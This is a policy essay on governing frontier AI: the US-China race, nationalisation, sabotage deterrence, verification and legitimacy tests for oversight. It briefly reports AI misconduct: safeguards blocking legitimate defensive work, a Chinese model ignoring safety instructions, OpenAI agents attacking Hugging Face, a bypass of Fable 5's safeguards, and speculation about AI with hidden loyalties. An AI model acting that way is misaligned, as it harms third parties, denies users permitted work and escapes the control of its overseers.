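President Trump has long argued that regulation would slow American innovation and help China take the lead (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). On this view, a country that reviews its models carefully will lose its lead, and the world will have to live with the rival's models and whatever safeguards they have. One reason to worry about those safeguards is a report by Irregular, cited by Mint, that a model from China's Z.AI carried out complex cyberattacks in simulations and repeatedly ignored safety instructions in separate tests.

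The argument for less oversight works only if the race is close, reviews take away much of the leader's lead, and safety work doesn't help the leader stay ahead.

The race looks fairly close, since the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are about four to six months behind the frontier. But the administration often describes a much bigger lead. In August Trump said that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" (The Morung Express' *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026)). The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in May that the two countries could hold talks because "we are in the lead" (CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026)). If the lead is large, the country can take a month for review without losing it. The administration can't consistently cite a large lead to justify talks and then oppose oversight on the grounds that the race is close.

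How much a review sets developers back depends on what it delays. A review before release delays sales but not work on the next model, whereas a limit on development delays both. Suppose American developers are five months ahead and have to wait three months before using each new model to build its successor. A rival that moves at the same speed but never waits would catch up during the second wait. This is a serious objection to Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, at least if only American companies observe it. The objection is weaker if Chinese developers depend on learning from American models, for instance by distillation, because slowing American developers would then slow Chinese developers too.

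### Does a fast leader keep its lead?

A developer that advances quickly without protecting its work may also help its rival advance. In January a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. In early October police arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Neither case involved model weights, and Mint, which reports both, does not connect the second to any government.

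Slowing down to improve security can increase a country's expected lead over a rival. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country is six months ahead, but there is a 50% chance that its rival will steal the weights and erase the lead. Its expected lead is 0.5 × 6, or three months. If it spends one month on security, its lead shrinks to five months, but if that work cuts the chance of theft to 20%, its expected lead rises to 0.8 × 5, or four months.

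Chips matter too, because a rival with stolen weights still needs computing power to run them. The administration's approval of chip sales to China is hard to reconcile with its argument that there is no time for oversight. According to Lau and colleagues, licensing records show that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China.

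China can also get computing power indirectly. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist. If such chips are as important as officials say, a few months of lax enforcement could help China more than a month-long review of an American model.

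Safety work can help the leader as well. In 2022 OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models to follow instructions better, using a technique developed partly for safety. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. Armies and banks also have little use for an agent that ignores the limits set for it.

But some safeguards put the leader at a disadvantage. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. The models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). An oversight system that doesn't distinguish defenders from attackers would push more customers toward Chinese models.

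Rivalry between states is a persuasive argument against long pauses that only one country observes, but a weak one against short reviews before release. It is also an argument for strict rules on the security of model weights and chips.

### The case for state direction

Others think a technology this important shouldn't be left to private companies at all. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that AI would soon be able to automate AI research, and that the companies' weak security would let China steal the results. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could handle superintelligence. He also thought a secure lead would give the United States time to make its systems safe. (He has since founded an investment firm that bets on AI.)

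In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental task. The commission wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with leading AI and cloud companies, and the Pentagon to give the industry's orders its highest priority rating, but it did not propose nationalisation.

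The state could take control to different degrees:

- As a large customer, it can demand changes to a model or to the contract, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic.
- It can buy part of a developer. In 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, and a "golden share" in US Steel that lets the president veto certain decisions. A golden share in an AI developer could include a veto over releases. An ordinary stake would give the government less control and an interest in higher sales.
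- It can merge the companies' main research into a joint venture. Aschenbrenner expected something like this, with the companies nominally private but working as closely with the government as makers of fighter jets do.
- It can run a single national project, own the weights and decide who uses them.

The United States has used only the first of these on frontier developers so far. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project, gives scientists a shared AI platform at the Energy Department but doesn't take over the development of frontier models.

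### The Atomic Energy Acts

The United States has put a new technology under state control before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made a civilian commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. The act also treated information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment someone worked it out, even if that person had no connection with the government.

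In 1954 Congress let private companies build and own reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, though the government continued to own the fuel for another ten years. One argument for the change was that the United States might otherwise fall behind the Soviet Union and Britain in nuclear power. Competition with other states had thus helped justify first a state monopoly and then private industry.

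The Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power while regulating it, and critics came to think it was too lenient. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its licensing work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Super Intelligence Force has a similar double task.

The parallel fails in several ways. The government already owned the atomic industry in 1946 because it had paid for nearly all of it, whereas private investors funded today's AI companies. To take over Anthropic, the government would have to pay its shareholders fair compensation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, in a post reproduced by Common Dreams, calls Anthropic a trillion-dollar company. Buying it might therefore cost almost 30 times as much as the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion, or very roughly $35 billion in today's money. The government would also need Congress's approval,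 because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority.

In 1946 atomic energy also had almost no customers, whereas businesses around the world now rely on AI models every day. A reactor runs for decades, so a licensing process of several years is tolerable, but an AI model can fall behind within months. The lesson from 1954 that transfers best is that a government can keep control over a technology's most dangerous uses while licensing companies to run the rest.

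### What would a national project gain and lose?

Security is the best argument for a national project. The government can vet staff, run classified sites and use its own counterintelligence services. Even so, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. A project that also served commercial customers would be harder to protect, because it would have to run the model in many data centres.

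The government probably could not run such a project well. It has struggled to pay and keep enough experts for a small testing centre. It could use contractors, as the Manhattan Project did, but then the same people would do the work, and the main changes would be who gave the orders and who could see the results. A single project would also remove competition between methods. If its leaders chose the wrong one, no American company outside the project would be there to show that another worked better.

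Outsiders would probably learn less under state control than they do now. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission assured people who lived downwind of its Nevada test site that they were in no danger. In 1990 Congress created a fund to compensate those who had developed certain cancers. The commission could mislead people for so long partly because it controlled both the tests and the information about them. The public knows about the AI incidents of 2026, though incompletely, because Hugging Face, an independent company, disclosed the attack on it and the developers then published reports.

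State control would also concentrate power. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, and could go to court when the Pentagon retaliated. If the government owned the model, no company could refuse it. Supporters can rightly reply that a few unelected chief executives already hold great power, but those executives compete with each other and have to obey laws that the government enforces. A government that also owned the companies would be much harder to check.

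How rival states react might matter most. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that a drive for a superweapon and global control would provoke hostile countermeasures. Merging American developers would end the race between them. But China might take the merger as proof that the United States was seeking dominance, and speed up its own work.

Allies might react too. The 1946 act cut Britain off from American atomic research, to which British scientists had contributed, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. Allied governments experienced a limited form of such a cutoff in June 2026, when their citizens lost access to two Anthropic models.

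### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They reject a hands-off policy, a voluntary moratorium and an American monopoly, and argue that the major powers already deter one another through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

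The idea is that no major power would let a rival gain a decisive advantage from AI. A state that saw a rival getting close could damage the rival's project, so each state has a reason not to seek such an advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of escalation that begins with cyberattacks and corrupting the rival's models and ends with destroying data centres or chip supply chains. Precedents include the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. To make deterrence more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states make the ladder clear to each other, build large data centres away from cities and allow inspections.

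Deterrence of this kind depends heavily on what each state believes about the other. Suppose a state thinks there is a probability *q* that a rival's project will bring a decisive advantage, and that this would cost it an amount *D*. An attack has a chance *s* of stopping the project and costs *R* in retaliation. The attack is worthwhile if

*s* × *q* × *D* > *R*

With *D* = 100, *R* = 10 and *s* = 0.5, the state should attack if *q* is above 20%, so it could attack a project that it thinks is probably harmless. If better defences reduce *s* to 0.1, the state shouldn't attack even when it is certain of the danger, so the threat no longer deters anyone.

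Each case matches a published objection. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't reliably observe each other's progress towards superintelligence, because satellites can show a data centre but not whether the model inside has learnt to improve itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also doubts the comparison with nuclear deterrence.

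In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states will therefore be tempted by sabotage whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and that the right measures could turn that temptation into stable deterrence. Their argument is a good reason to prepare for sabotage, but it doesn't show that the measures would work.

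In July 2026, OpenAI took a week to find out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. A company whose training run suddenly failed might likewise be unable to tell whether the cause was a foreign attack, a bug or one of its own models, and its government could retaliate against the wrong country.

### Agreed limits

The United States and China could also agree to restrain themselves. They decided at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold formal talks on AI. Both governments worry that terrorists and criminal gangs will misuse it, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). They held the talks in New York in September, the first under Trump's administration, and Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

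That same week Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and on 24 September he posted that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. A day later the White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump's positions may be consistent, since he objects to international bodies that could constrain the United States, and a bilateral channel leaves each government free to do as it likes.

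Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump announced "joint guardrails" because he feared the technology "may be too super". WGCU reports that he gave no details.

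The military agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They also still have to settle which operations count as major. As of 4 December, the two countries have a forum, a planned channel and an oral understanding, but no published limit on what either may build. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami this month.

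Other countries are trying to widen the discussion. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council against using safety as an excuse to deny countries technology. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to adopt a safety pact at its November 2027 summit in Manchester. He would need American and Chinese consent, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which draws on Politico.

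### What verification would need

Amodei told the Security Council that countries should start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's compliance, and then build a global alert system. The order makes political sense, but some of the agreements countries could reach most easily are very hard to verify.

A ban on AI-designed biological weapons would be hard to verify, because a laboratory could run the model on a modest computer without any outward sign. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans the weapons but has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme after signing it. The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is also hard to verify. An inspector might confirm that a weapon has an approval button, but not that the officer who presses it has time to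 think.

A limit on training runs is easier to verify, because large runs need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a large secret stock.
2. Each chip occasionally records a snapshot of the weights it is working on.
3. The developer keeps a record of how it trained the model.
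4. Inspectors repeat small parts of the training and check that the results match the snapshots.

Done well, this could confirm the size of a training run without giving the inspectors the model. It would need chips with trustworthy recording features, inspectors in both countries, and an agreement on what happens when the figures don't match. It would miss improvements from better methods and reveal little about how a military used the finished model. Parts of the first step are already appearing for other reasons. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud companies to verify the location of its chips.

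An incident channel needs no inspectors, so it is the easiest part of the September agreement to put into practice. It would depend on each government knowing what its own companies' models had done and being willing to admit it. Requiring American companies to report incidents to their government would make the channel more useful on the American side.

Export controls slow China down and give Washington something to offer in return for limits. But Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators expect further curbs to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are "probably many years behind". As long as they remain behind, a register of chips from American companies and their suppliers would cover much of the advanced computing power in both countries. Once China can make enough of its own chips, such a register will work only if Beijing agrees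 to open its factories to inspection.

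## What would make government oversight legitimate?

The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic took two models off the market within hours, and the courts might have found it lawful. That still leaves open whether one official should have been able to do this with a letter that the government never officially published.

A government action is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept the government's right to decide, even when they think the decision was wrong, just as losing candidates accept the results of an election. This is different from being legal, which means existing law permits the action, and from being effective, which means the action reduces the harm in question.

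An action can pass one of these tests and fail another. Export law exempts most decisions from the usual grounds for suing an agency, so an official can obey the law without properly explaining a decision to anyone. A judge could ban an open-weight model after a fair hearing and still achieve nothing, because people had already downloaded it. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026), assumes that rivals were only months behind the models in the June letter. If he is right, officials who skip fair procedures to restrict one model may gain less safety than they think.

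Legitimacy also has practical value because current US oversight depends largely on what developers choose to share, and a developer that expects arbitrary treatment will tell the government as little as it can.

### Seven tests

The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree when someone can interfere with them at will, even if that person is kind. Administrative law, which governs how agencies make decisions, applies much the same idea to officials. It suggests seven tests for oversight of AI models.

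The power to block a model should come from the legislature. Blocking a model costs some people money and protects others from harm, and reasonable people disagree about how much risk to accept. Elected representatives have the best claim to decide this, and officials who create their own powers can also expand them. The 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal takes this principle unusually far. Biometric Update reports that the energy secretary could propose a new definition of the systems the bill covers, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. That would keep Congress in control, though the definition might become outdated.

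Developers should know the rules in advance. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that secret or retroactive rules fail as law because nobody can follow them. A developer needs to know the standard months before a release, when it makes many of its safety decisions. The blog post *Fable 6 The Return of the King* describes release after June as depending instead on sign-off from several potential veto points, starting with Commerce and the Pentagon.

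Officials should give the affected developer their reasons and evidence. Having to write reasons down exposes weak ones, and the developer may be the only party able to spot a technical mistake. This duty applies even when national security is at stake. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a US Navy site. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it.

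Remedies should be proportionate and expire unless officials justify them again. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that when the Commerce Department withdrew its controls on Anthropic's models, it said that it "reserves the right to reevaluate". Anthropic therefore got its models back without learning what might lead the department to restrict them again. Proportion also requires mild remedies, because an agency that can only shut a model down will be tempted to act too late. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to make companies close safety gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

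Officials should treat rival companies alike. In June, the administration issued a binding order to Anthropic but only made a request to OpenAI. Longer Ramblings' *Fables* calls the order far more heavy-handed, but argues that the restrictions on OpenAI show the administration was applying a more general principle than dislike of Anthropic. The cases also differed in a relevant way, because Anthropic's Fable 5 was already on sale when someone found a way around its safeguards. But Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Publishing the reasons for the order would have helped outsiders tell which it was.

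The decision-maker should be independent of both the industry and the officeholder. Rasser recounts that Emil Michael, a member of the Super Intelligence Force, has publicly called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" with "a god-complex". According to Lau and colleagues, House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the commerce secretary's family influenced his handling of chip exports. Neither case proves that an official acted improperly, but a company can't be expected to trust a decision-maker who has insulted its chief executive or may have a stake in another company's success.

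Finally, courts and the legislature should be able to review what officials did. Courts can correct individual decisions, and the legislature can notice patterns and change the law. The Center for American Progress wants both to review any restriction on a model, whatever legal authority officials use, and suggests that Congress might be able to override a restriction. An override would be a useful last resort, though a vote on one company's product could easily become partisan.

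### How much has to stay secret?

The US government keeps the threshold that makes a model "covered" classified. If it published a detailed description, attackers could learn which methods worry officials most, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. But a company can't show that the National Security Agency misapplied a standard the company has never seen, and the public can't tell whether officials treat competing companies alike.

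This conflict is less severe if the government publishes the standard but keeps the test questions secret. A driving examiner can publish what a candidate must be able to do without revealing the route. Similarly, the government could announce that a model is covered if it can break into a defended company network without human help, and keep the networks it uses for testing secret.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens, and the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes a similar public scale for AI that would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Agencies would have six months to publish the levels. UK AISI already describes its cyber ranges in some detail, and no harm has been reported so far. There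 is a strong case for classifying test tasks and unrepaired software flaws, but not for classifying the whole threshold.

Some evidence will still have to stay secret, and judges with access to classified material can examine it. The United States has used a secret court to approve intelligence surveillance since 1978. A weakness of this approach is that the court usually hears only from the government. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications the court had approved for monitoring a former Trump campaign adviser. The judge therefore also needs to hear from a lawyer with a security clearance who represents the developer. Large developers can employ such lawyers, but smaller ones would need a public panel to choose from.

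The inspector general found what the judges had missed because he could read the underlying files. Inspectors general are a good check on secret work, but they are vulnerable. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night. A law should therefore not rely on a single inspector. It could also give the files to Congress's own auditors and to committee members from both parties.

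An agency could inform the public by publishing its decision within days, with sensitive passages removed, and the rest after perhaps 90 days unless a judge agreed to a longer delay. Waiting reduces the risk of publication. Details of a software flaw, for example, become much less dangerous once most users have installed the fix. But the full decision would come too late to help a developer whose model is on hold, so the developer would still need a closed hearing.

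### Acting first and hearing the case soon after

Requiring a hearing before every emergency order would sometimes leave a dangerous model running for days. The US Supreme Court has let officials act first in other fields. In 1908 it allowed Chicago's health inspectors to seize rotten poultry without a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. In 1988 it allowed bank regulators to suspend a bank's president before hearing him, although he might have to wait 90 days for a decision. His indictment by a grand jury was a safeguard, because it meant that someone other than the regulator had already examined the evidence.

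For a frontier model, the equivalent might be a report from an independent verification organisation or a judge's quick approval. A workable emergency procedure could look like this:

1. On day 0, officials order the developer to restrict the model and give a short written reason.
2. By day 2, the developer gets the unclassified evidence, and its cleared lawyer gets the rest.
3. By day 7, a judge hears both sides and ends, narrows or extends the order.
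4. If officials have not gone to the judge by then, the order lapses.

American surveillance law already works roughly this way in emergencies, when the attorney general can approve surveillance immediately but has to apply to the secret court within seven days.

A tight deadline for the hearing also helps officials, because it makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. Suppose switching a model off costs $50 million a day, and doing so immediately would prevent $5 billion of damage if the model is dangerous. If the hearing comes after 7 days, switching the model off first costs $350 million, which is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 7%. If the hearing comes after 45 days, it costs $2.25 billion, and the chance would have to be above 45%.

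The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to this procedure. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, officials would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, unless the danger was too urgent. Congress would get a copy of every order. The developer would have to request the "expedited" hearing, and the summary doesn't specify a number of days. It would be better to make the hearing automatic, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not dare to request one. In June, the first lawsuit came from one of Anthropic's customers, not from Anthropic.

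Anthropic's draft bill would make the Commerce Department persuade a judge before it acts. This can be quick, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes after hearing only one side. But a judge who has to rule on a technical claim overnight may defer to the government. The hearing a week later, when the developer has had time to reply, probably offers more protection than the judge's initial approval.

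### Does review favour the biggest companies?

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to supervise. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) fears that reviewing each model could create a bottleneck that "only the best-capitalized incumbents can navigate". In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), he compares the June order with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s plan for encryption with a built-in key for the government, and with that decade's export controls on encryption. He thinks a security rule can protect incumbents and slow innovation long before anyone admits that it does. A start-up might have to spend its research budget on the lawyers and security-cleared engineers that a large developer can keep on staff for reviews.

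Rasser replies that capture is more likely without a proper agency. In June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his researchers' findings about Fable 5 to the treasury secretary, and the Commerce Department acted within about a day. Amazon develops its own models, though it has also invested heavily in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to sabotage the company. But a small company with the same findings would have struggled to reach a cabinet secretary. Rasser calls a system in which unvalidated corporate claims dictate public outcomes "the very definition of capture".

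Much of what has happened since supports him. About 20 organisations got early access to the main version of GPT-5.6 with the White House's approval, and Steptoe reports that the list wasn't public and nobody could apply to join it. Heath observes that the order directs agencies to design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other group. He also cites a law firm that advised companies to approach the relevant agencies "proactively" if they hoped to become trusted partners.

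However, Heath doesn't think making the system mandatory would solve the problem. He thinks it could lock in the advantages insiders already have, which is a fair warning about a law that the leading developers help write. Whether a formal system is better therefore depends on its details. Size thresholds can exempt small companies, public rulemaking lets outsiders object, and an open application process gives a rural hospital the same route to early access as a large bank.

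*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the White House might create another kind of watchdog, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. American brokers fund that private body, and the government's securities regulator supervises it. A similar body for AI could pay experts well and would be less exposed to a president's wishes, but it would be closer to the industry. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, each would have much more influence over it than any one of thousands of brokers has over the financial body.

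### Early access for one party

The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which a president makes only his own party a trusted partner before an election. That party could use the new model to analyse voters, write tailored messages or find weaknesses in its own computer systems, while the other party would have only older models.

An official could do this without breaking the executive order, because the order doesn't define "trusted partner" or require anyone to publish the list of partners. Officials have some reason to keep the list from the public, since thieves could use it to choose targets. But they could still publish the criteria and give the names to congressional leaders of both parties. A simple additional rule would prevent any party or campaign from getting a model before its opponents do.

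A government could also use its control over releases to influence what models say. Stout worries that officials might pressure developers over lawful content or involve them in surveillance the law doesn't permit. A developer waiting for permission to sell its main product would find it hard to refuse. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would therefore limit federal examiners to national security and keep them out of content moderation and business decisions. These limits would be easier to enforce if developers could report improper requests to a court or an inspector general.

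In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider more extreme abuse. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, but AI systems doing the same work might not refuse. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. Their scenario is speculative and requires far more capable AI than governments have now. But secret early access would be a step towards exclusive access, and guarding against it is a small burden compared with the possible harm. Company executives could also abuse such access, which is a reason to supervise them as well as officials.

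### Who can judge the models?

All of these procedures depend on someone outside the company being able to tell whether a model is dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the central requirements of OpenAI's proposed federal law, including its severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. If only the developer understands its model, an official may approve whatever the developer recommends or reject it on instinct.

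Legitimate oversight depends partly on giving experts and officials different jobs. If a developer estimates a 2% chance that its model will cause a disaster, and an outside evaluator estimates 8%, experts can debate the tests behind those estimates. But they have no special authority to decide whether society should tolerate a 5% risk, just as an engineer has no special authority to decide how much a town should spend on flood defences. The legislature, or an agency following its instructions, should set the acceptable level of risk before anyone knows which company's model is under review.

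The experts should also be able to disagree openly. An agency could get a second assessment from someone the developer didn't choose, and publish dissenting opinions along with the decision. Courts can then check whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its choice, without repeating the science, as they already do with medicines and power stations.

The developer's better knowledge also affects the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act sensibly makes the commerce secretary justify an emergency order. But much of the evidence is on the developer's computers, and a company could win its hearing by withholding it. A judge should therefore be free to assume that any records a developer refuses to produce would support the government's case.

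### What the public wants

Surveys show broad support for regulation. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026, 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans (Hendrix). The podcaster Rob Wiblin reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. He also reports that four in five, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development.

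That last result matches a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults from spring 2025. Respondents chose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if that meant slower development, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Those who chose to keep the rules didn't necessarily want licensing, and some may have been thinking mainly of their personal data. The survey also predates the events of 2026.

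It is harder to tell how much people care. NBC's exit poll combined AI and data centres, and a voter angry about a data centre next door may have no opinion on who should test frontier models. Wiblin, who wants much stricter regulation, thinks AI was perhaps only the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash against the government.

These majorities justify Congress in passing a law, and they make it hard to claim that Americans want the industry left alone. They don't show which law to pass or give officials a mandate to act without one. A majority can decide how much risk a country accepts, but its support doesn't make the treatment of a particular company fair. This could matter after a serious accident, when Wiblin expects that the public might be angry enough to want to see AI companies suffer. That is a good reason to settle the procedures beforehand.

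### Applying the tests

The table compares the main systems and proposals. It assumes that Congress passes the three bills as their sponsors have described them. A dash means that the main published accounts don't cover the point.

| | US framework | FRONTIER (July text) | SAFE | MONITOR | EU | Self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Authority from the legislature** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but less clear for emergency orders | No |
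| **Rules known in advance** | No | Mostly | Once the agency sets standards | – | Mostly | Yes, but the company can change them |
| **Reasons and evidence** | Only if officials choose | Yes | "Due process" | – | Yes | The company chooses what to publish |
| **Proportionate, temporary remedies** | None defined | Strict time limits, few mild remedies | – | No release without approval | Mild to severe | The company decides |
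| **Like treatment of rivals** | Outsiders can't check | Same rules within each size tier | Same standards | – | Same rules for all | Each company has its own rules |
| **Independence** | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | From officials, but not from industry |
| **Review** | No rights under the order | Courts and Congress | – | – | Courts and Parliament | Mostly lawsuits after harm |

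The secret framework has the weakest claim to legitimacy. The delay to GPT-5.6 suggests that developers don't feel free to decline the government's requests, which undercuts the argument that a voluntary scheme needs no such safeguards. The administration could fix many of the framework's problems without Congress by publishing it, along with the criteria for trusted partners and a written reason for each request, but the framework would still lack authority from Congress.

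On paper, FRONTIER does best, but independence is its weakest point. The commerce secretary would issue the emergency orders and also appoint the under secretary who licenses the verification organisations. Those organisations would work for the developers they assess. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verification organisations were independent of the industry, which might expose a problem but wouldn't correct it.

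Making the agency itself independent is hard. Congress could try to protect its head from dismissal, but the Supreme Court struck down such protection for the single director of the consumer finance agency in 2020. Jayapal's charter proposal would instead fund its new authority through charter fees and have a bipartisan council of state attorneys general advise it (Broadband Breakfast). Fees would protect the authority from budget cuts but would also make it depend on the companies it charters. The automatic hearing before a judge seems a more reliable safeguard, because it works even if the agency's head is loyal to the president.

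MONITOR's requirement that models be approved before release isn't illegitimate in itself, since most people accept the same requirement for medicines. A deadline after which developers could release a model without a decision would stop officials from blocking it by doing nothing. This would be risky for open-weight models, because their release can't be undone, so the agency should be able to ask a judge for more time.

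SAFE's emergency powers would take effect long before most of its other rules, so officials might suspend models before the agency had published the standards developers must meet. The sponsors promise "due process", and the final text should explain what that means during this period.

The EU system is the only government system in the table that already combines published law, a power to block models and judicial review. Its weak point is the Commission's emergency power, which rests on a regulation the Commission itself adopted. The Commission is also a political body that wants to attract AI companies as well as supervise them. It has not yet restricted a frontier model under these rules, so nobody knows how well the protections work in practice.

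Self-regulation is harder to reject than its column suggests. A company normally doesn't need permission to sell its own product, and independence from the government has value, since it allowed Anthropic to refuse the Pentagon's demands over surveillance. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI tested them. A company's right to run its own business doesn't extend to deciding how much danger other people should accept.
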